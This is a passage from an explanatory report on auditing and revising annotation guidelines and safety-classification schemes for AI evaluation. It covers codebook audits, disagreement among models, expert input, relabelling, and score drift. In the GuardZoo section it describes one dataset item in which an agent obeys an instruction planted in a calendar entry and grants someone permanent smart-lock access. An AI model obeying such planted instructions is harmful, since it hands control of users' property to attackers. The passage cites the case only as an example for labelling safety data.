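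Their codebook audit has five steps. They tested it on that team's guideline for sorting politicians' statements about European summits, and on another for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Neither guideline involves ratings of AI outputs, but the method applies to any written scheme with gold labels.

The audit begins by screening the categories. A language model, here Llama 3.3, labels a set of items, and the team uses the gold labels to calculate each category's precision (the share of items given the label that belong in the category), recall (the share of items belonging in the category that receive the label) and F1 score, which combines the two. The team flags the category with the lowest F1 score if it is clearly worse than the next lowest. It also flags the category with the largest gap between precision and recall if the gap is unlikely to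 be due to chance.

Across 573 news reports, the "Other" category had the lowest F1, at 0.40. The category for government attacks on civilians had the largest gap between precision (85%) and recall (46%).

Next, the team counts how often the model confuses one category with another. Llama labelled only 42% of the "Other" reports correctly and put 30% of them under "Assassination". The team then reads five to ten reports for each common confusion and decides what caused it.

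| What the team finds | Source of the error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the gold label | The model | Leave the guideline alone |
| The rule supports the model's label, or similar items have different gold labels | The gold labels | Record the problem and leave the guideline alone |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would settle the case | The guideline | Revise it if the same flaw recurs in most of the items read |
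| Only a new criterion could settle the case | The concept | Leave the decision to experts in the subject |

The fourth step is to revise the faulty entries one at a time, so that the team can see the effect of each change. The fifth is to test each version on items that were not used in the diagnosis. The team does not make further changes based on these results, because it could then keep adjusting the wording until it happened to suit those items.

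#### Why most errors lead to no revision

Tai and Li revise only defects that recur and can be repaired. For example, they left the entry for attacks on civilians unchanged despite its low recall. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different gold labels, some as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on militants, so any clear rule would have contradicted some of the labels.

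Revising the guideline for a single odd item would make it longer without helping much with other items. Adding a criterion is riskier because it can change what the category means, and a closer match with existing labels doesn't justify such a change.

The definition of "Other" covered events that were "not easily categorized", which gave no positive reason for choosing the label. A revision limited it to reports with too little information about the attacker and target, and to events outside every other category. The definition of "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a clarification allowed the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds. A second revision required evidence that the killer had singled out the victim.

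The guideline for politicians' statements contradicted itself. One passage treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as merely descriptive, while another allowed politicians to claim credit for future results. Tai and Li decided that a statement giving credit to a specific actor counts as a credit statement even if it is about the future. They classify this as a clarification, but they could have resolved the contradiction in favor of either passage, so they were also deciding what the category means.

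The table shows F1 scores on new items before and after the revisions.

| Guideline | Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Political violence | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Political violence | Riot (entry not revised) | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Political violence | Average of 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Summit statements | Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 |
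| Summit statements | Claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Summit statements | Shifting blame | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Summit statements | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |

Results for "Riot" improved because the model put fewer riots under "Other". The average for political violence barely changed, partly because recall for attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%. The gain for "Assassination" was small enough to be due to chance.

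A revision can also help one model but not another. For the summit statements, a revision based on the errors of Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. The political violence revisions helped both models.

Tai and Li warn that a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the gold labels more closely, not that the revised category describes the concept better. If those labels came from a rule that classified harm by topic, a model following the same rule would score very well, and the audit would reveal nothing to repair.

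### Revision driven by disagreement between models

Many projects have few gold labels to check against. Berlin and Swanda instead look for passages that language models from different companies interpret differently. They have several models label 200 to 300 conversations for each category. Software then traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a change, which a person accepts, modifies or rejects. The models then relabel the same conversations to check whether the change settled the disagreement without creating new ones.

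Berlin and Swanda report that constitutions reduced disagreement by a factor of up to 57. The largest reduction was for harassment, where GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 when given the constitution. The smallest, for hateful content, was a factor of about 1.5. Both figures compare a short definition with a finished constitution, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the revision process.

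The harassment constitution's history is better evidence about revision. Its F1 against human labels on HarmBench rose from 0.47 in the first version to 0.65 in version 1.5. The published error rates imply that people had marked about 40 of the 392 conversations as harassment. The first version missed 26 of these, including 17 requests for defamatory material about politicians, while version 1.5 missed about 19. The changes were narrow. For example, under one, a threat quoted in a news report is not harassing content, and under another, asking a chatbot to improve a threat shows harmful intent.

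The revised constitution still missed nearly half of what people called harassment. Berlin and Swanda argue that people often fail to follow the constitution, so some of this gap may reflect the raters' errors. For the same reason, the rise in F1 is weaker evidence that the definition improved.

#### Where experts' time helps most

He and colleagues compared three ways for experts to help with revision. Two education researchers had spent six months developing a guideline that sorts what tutors say to pupils into 29 types, such as particular teaching strategies. For the experiment, He and colleagues went back to the earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 new remarks. They measured disagreement about each remark with this formula:

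disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum covers all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. The result is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. If three choose one label and three choose another, it is about 0.39.

The experts then worked on labels with varying amounts of disagreement. They checked a model's proposed edits, answered its questions about unclear rules, or labelled disputed remarks and explained their choices. In the last two methods, a model used their input to rewrite the guideline. The table shows how often the six models' combined labels then matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks.

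| Guideline | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | None beyond the original work | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked the model's edits | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on the version |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5%, depending on the version |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
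| The experts' own final version | About 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

The model could spot a disputed boundary but could only guess which side the experts would choose. Having the experts check its edits didn't help much, perhaps because they were reacting to a guess instead of making the judgement themselves. When the experts labelled disputed remarks, they didn't see the models' answers or the label that had caused each remark to be selected.

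These results don't show that three hours can replace six months. The experts had already finished the long project and knew the material well. They also completed the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last, so the earlier tasks may have helped them label. The study covers one project and two experts.

The comparison may also underrate the experts' final guideline. Once the experts agreed on a remark's label, they never revisited it, even if they later changed the rule. If they labelled a remark "encouragement" in February and narrowed that category in June, a model could lose a point for correctly applying the July guideline.

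### When models agree on a wrong reading

A method that looks for disagreement can't find a mistake that every model makes. Models trained on similar data may share a misconception, or they may rely more on their prior concept of a category than on the written rule.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges follow scoring rules by reversing the meaning of the rules for 1,000 health conversations and leaving the conversations and replies unchanged. A judge that followed the rules should always have reversed its verdict, but verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the test with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed rules, and some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Two judges that ignore a rule could agree perfectly even though the rule is useless.

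*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns that chains of models checking other models can amplify a shared preference, such as favouring fluency over accuracy. It recommends comparing the models' judgements with people's or with a standard drawn from the task. Berlin and Swanda use models from three companies because models from one company are more likely to share biases, but this only reduces the problem.

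A clear rule can also make models agree on the wrong answer. The first harassment constitution explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures. If every model had applied that exclusion to fabricated stories about politicians, their agreement would have hidden the problem that comparison with human labels revealed.

Teams can therefore have people check some of the items on which models agree. GuardZoo accepted the labels for 20,133 conversations on which three models agreed completely. If 5% of those labels were wrong, about 1,000 would be errors, and a random sample of 200 would contain about ten. The people checking should label the sample before seeing the models' answers.

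Tai and Li use another check, in which they replace category names with codes such as L001 but keep the definitions. If a model's labels change a lot, the model was probably relying on the names. In their tests, removing the names did not improve the labels in a way that would suggest a misleading name had caused the errors they found.

### What happens to the old labels

After revising a category scheme, a team has to decide what to do with the labels raters gave under the old one. Suppose a project's raters labeled 1,000 replies based on source documents, marking a reply "hallucination" if it contained any claim the source didn't support. The project now splits this category into "contradicted", for replies with a claim the source shows is false, and "unsupported", for replies with a claim the source doesn't address. A reply with both faults counts as contradicted.

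| Old label | What the project kept | Replies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | The label | 800 | Keep them out of both new categories |
| Hallucination | A note quoting the passage that the reply contradicts | 50 | Relabel as "contradicted" |
| Hallucination | The reply and the source, but no note | 110 | Have someone rate them again |
| Hallucination | The reply, but neither a note nor the source | 40 | Leave them unmapped |

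The old label for the last 40 replies is still correct under the old definition, but nobody recorded which kind of hallucination the rater saw. Suppose people rate the 110 replies again and find 66 contradicted. The project then has 116 contradicted replies, plus up to 40 more, so the true share is between 11.6% and 15.6%. If the 40 unmapped replies divide the same way as the 110, the best estimate is 14.0%. That assumption could fail if, for example, the missing sources were mostly long documents.

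The 800 negative labels were easy to map because the new categories cover nothing that the old one didn't. A broader category would take more work. If a harassment rule starts to include defamation of politicians, some conversations that raters correctly marked "not harassment" will now belong in the category, and the team has to search the old negatives for them.

A team that adopts Berlin and Swanda's separate labels for intent and content has the same difficulty with older safety datasets. It has to reread a conversation to convert a single "harassment" label into the two new ones.

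#### Relabelling nine safety datasets

Revising a category scheme can take a lot of work. GuardZoo took 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including 9,219 from AEGIS2.0. Some of these datasets recorded only whether an item was safe or unsafe. GuardZoo first aligned the categories and merged overlapping ones, leaving 19, then merged those that often occurred together, leaving 15. Hate speech and discrimination became one category, for example, so anyone who needs to separate them will have to label those items again.

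They relabelled everything rather than convert each old label to the nearest new one, because they decided that conversion "introduces mismatch and noise". Of the 16,423 items that were labelled unsafe after this, 35.17% belonged to more than one category, so converting each item to a single category would have left many labels incomplete.

In one item, a user asks an AI agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The new scheme records this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and unethical behaviour. A label of "unsafe" would be true but would not identify any of these three problems.

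Existing safety classifiers had similar trouble with the new categories. Without further training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 70% of items as safe or unsafe, but its average F1 for the specific categories was below 0.04. After training on GuardZoo labels, these figures rose to 88% and 0.69. Much of the original failure probably came from the classifier's different set of categories rather than an inability to recognise danger.

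### Comparisons over time

A revised scheme can make an AI system seem better or worse when only the rating method has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduces such a change with an LLM judge that scores replies from 0 to 4. The researchers kept the model and the scale the same but told the judge to penalise every error it noticed and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake the effect of the stricter rule for a decline in the system.

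A team can measure the effect by rating some old replies again under the new rule:

real change = (new system's score − old system's score) − (old replies' score under the new rule − their score under the old rule)

Suppose raters give a chatbot's replies an average score of 3.1 in March. In April, the developer updates both the chatbot and the rating guideline, and the average falls to 2.8. If the March replies average 2.7 when rescored under the April guideline, the guideline change lowered scores by 0.4 points and the chatbot improved by 0.1.

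Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune a system that suggests research ideas. The apparent improvement in its later suggestions disappeared once they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. But the correction was uncertain, because the average change in that idea's ratings could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 1.01. The result therefore leaves open whether tuning improved the suggestions.

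Repeating more items makes the correction more precise. The repeated items should also cover the kinds of reply that the new rule affects, since a stricter rule about citations, for example, would hardly change the scores of replies that have none. The team needs to store the guideline's version number with every label, or later users won't know which labels are comparable.

### Who decides

Software can find an ambiguous passage, but someone still has to choose what it should mean. Berlin and Swanda leave this choice to a person who reviews every draft. Most drafts were useful, but some conflicted with earlier rulings, and reviewers rejected those that went beyond the category's intended scope. Berlin and Swanda also suggest that a model might eventually revise a constitution by itself to improve a chosen score. Whoever picks the score and the labels it is based on would then be making the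 decision.

Who should revise a category depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. If they are standing in for the designers, the designers can settle an unclear rule. If they have authority as representatives of the public, a company takes that authority back when it rewrites a category because it dislikes their answers.

Cisco could therefore respond in two ways to the raters who didn't flag film piracy. It could explain its rule again, because its customers need to block piracy, or it could decide that the category should follow ordinary opinion about crime and change the rule. The number of raters who disagree can be a reason to examine the question, but Cisco still has to decide what the category is for.

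People outside a company can judge a revision only if they can see what changed. Berlin and Swanda keep their constitutions private because the documents contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour. A company with the same concern could still publish a summary of each revision and the number of test items whose labels changed.

### When no category fits

Raters are often the first to see an item that the scheme's designers didn't expect. Wan and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on rating subjective material and found that teams rarely change the labels once rating has begun. Raters who can't decide may have only "unsure" or "neutral" to choose from.

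A rater may answer "unsure" because the item lacks context, two categories fit equally well, none fits, or the question rests on a false assumption. A form can offer these reasons as separate answers, each with space for a short explanation. The team could then supply missing context, allow several labels, add a category or rewrite the question.

An "Other" option helps if the guideline explains when to use it, which the political violence guideline originally did not, and if the team reads what raters put there. Suppose raters mark 200 of 10,000 items "Other", and 80 of their notes describe an agent giving someone access without permission. The team then has good reason to consider a new category, and 80 examples to help define it.

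Writing explanations takes time, so raters who are paid per item lose money by doing it. Wan and colleagues recommend rewarding raters for detailed interpretations, for example by paying for time instead of per item. They also suggest letting raters add labels in their own words and asking them to explain their choices. A team could limit the cost by collecting explanations for only a sample of items. Even a brief note can save work later. If a rater quoted the contradicted passage, for example, the team can move the reply to a new category without having anyone rate it again.
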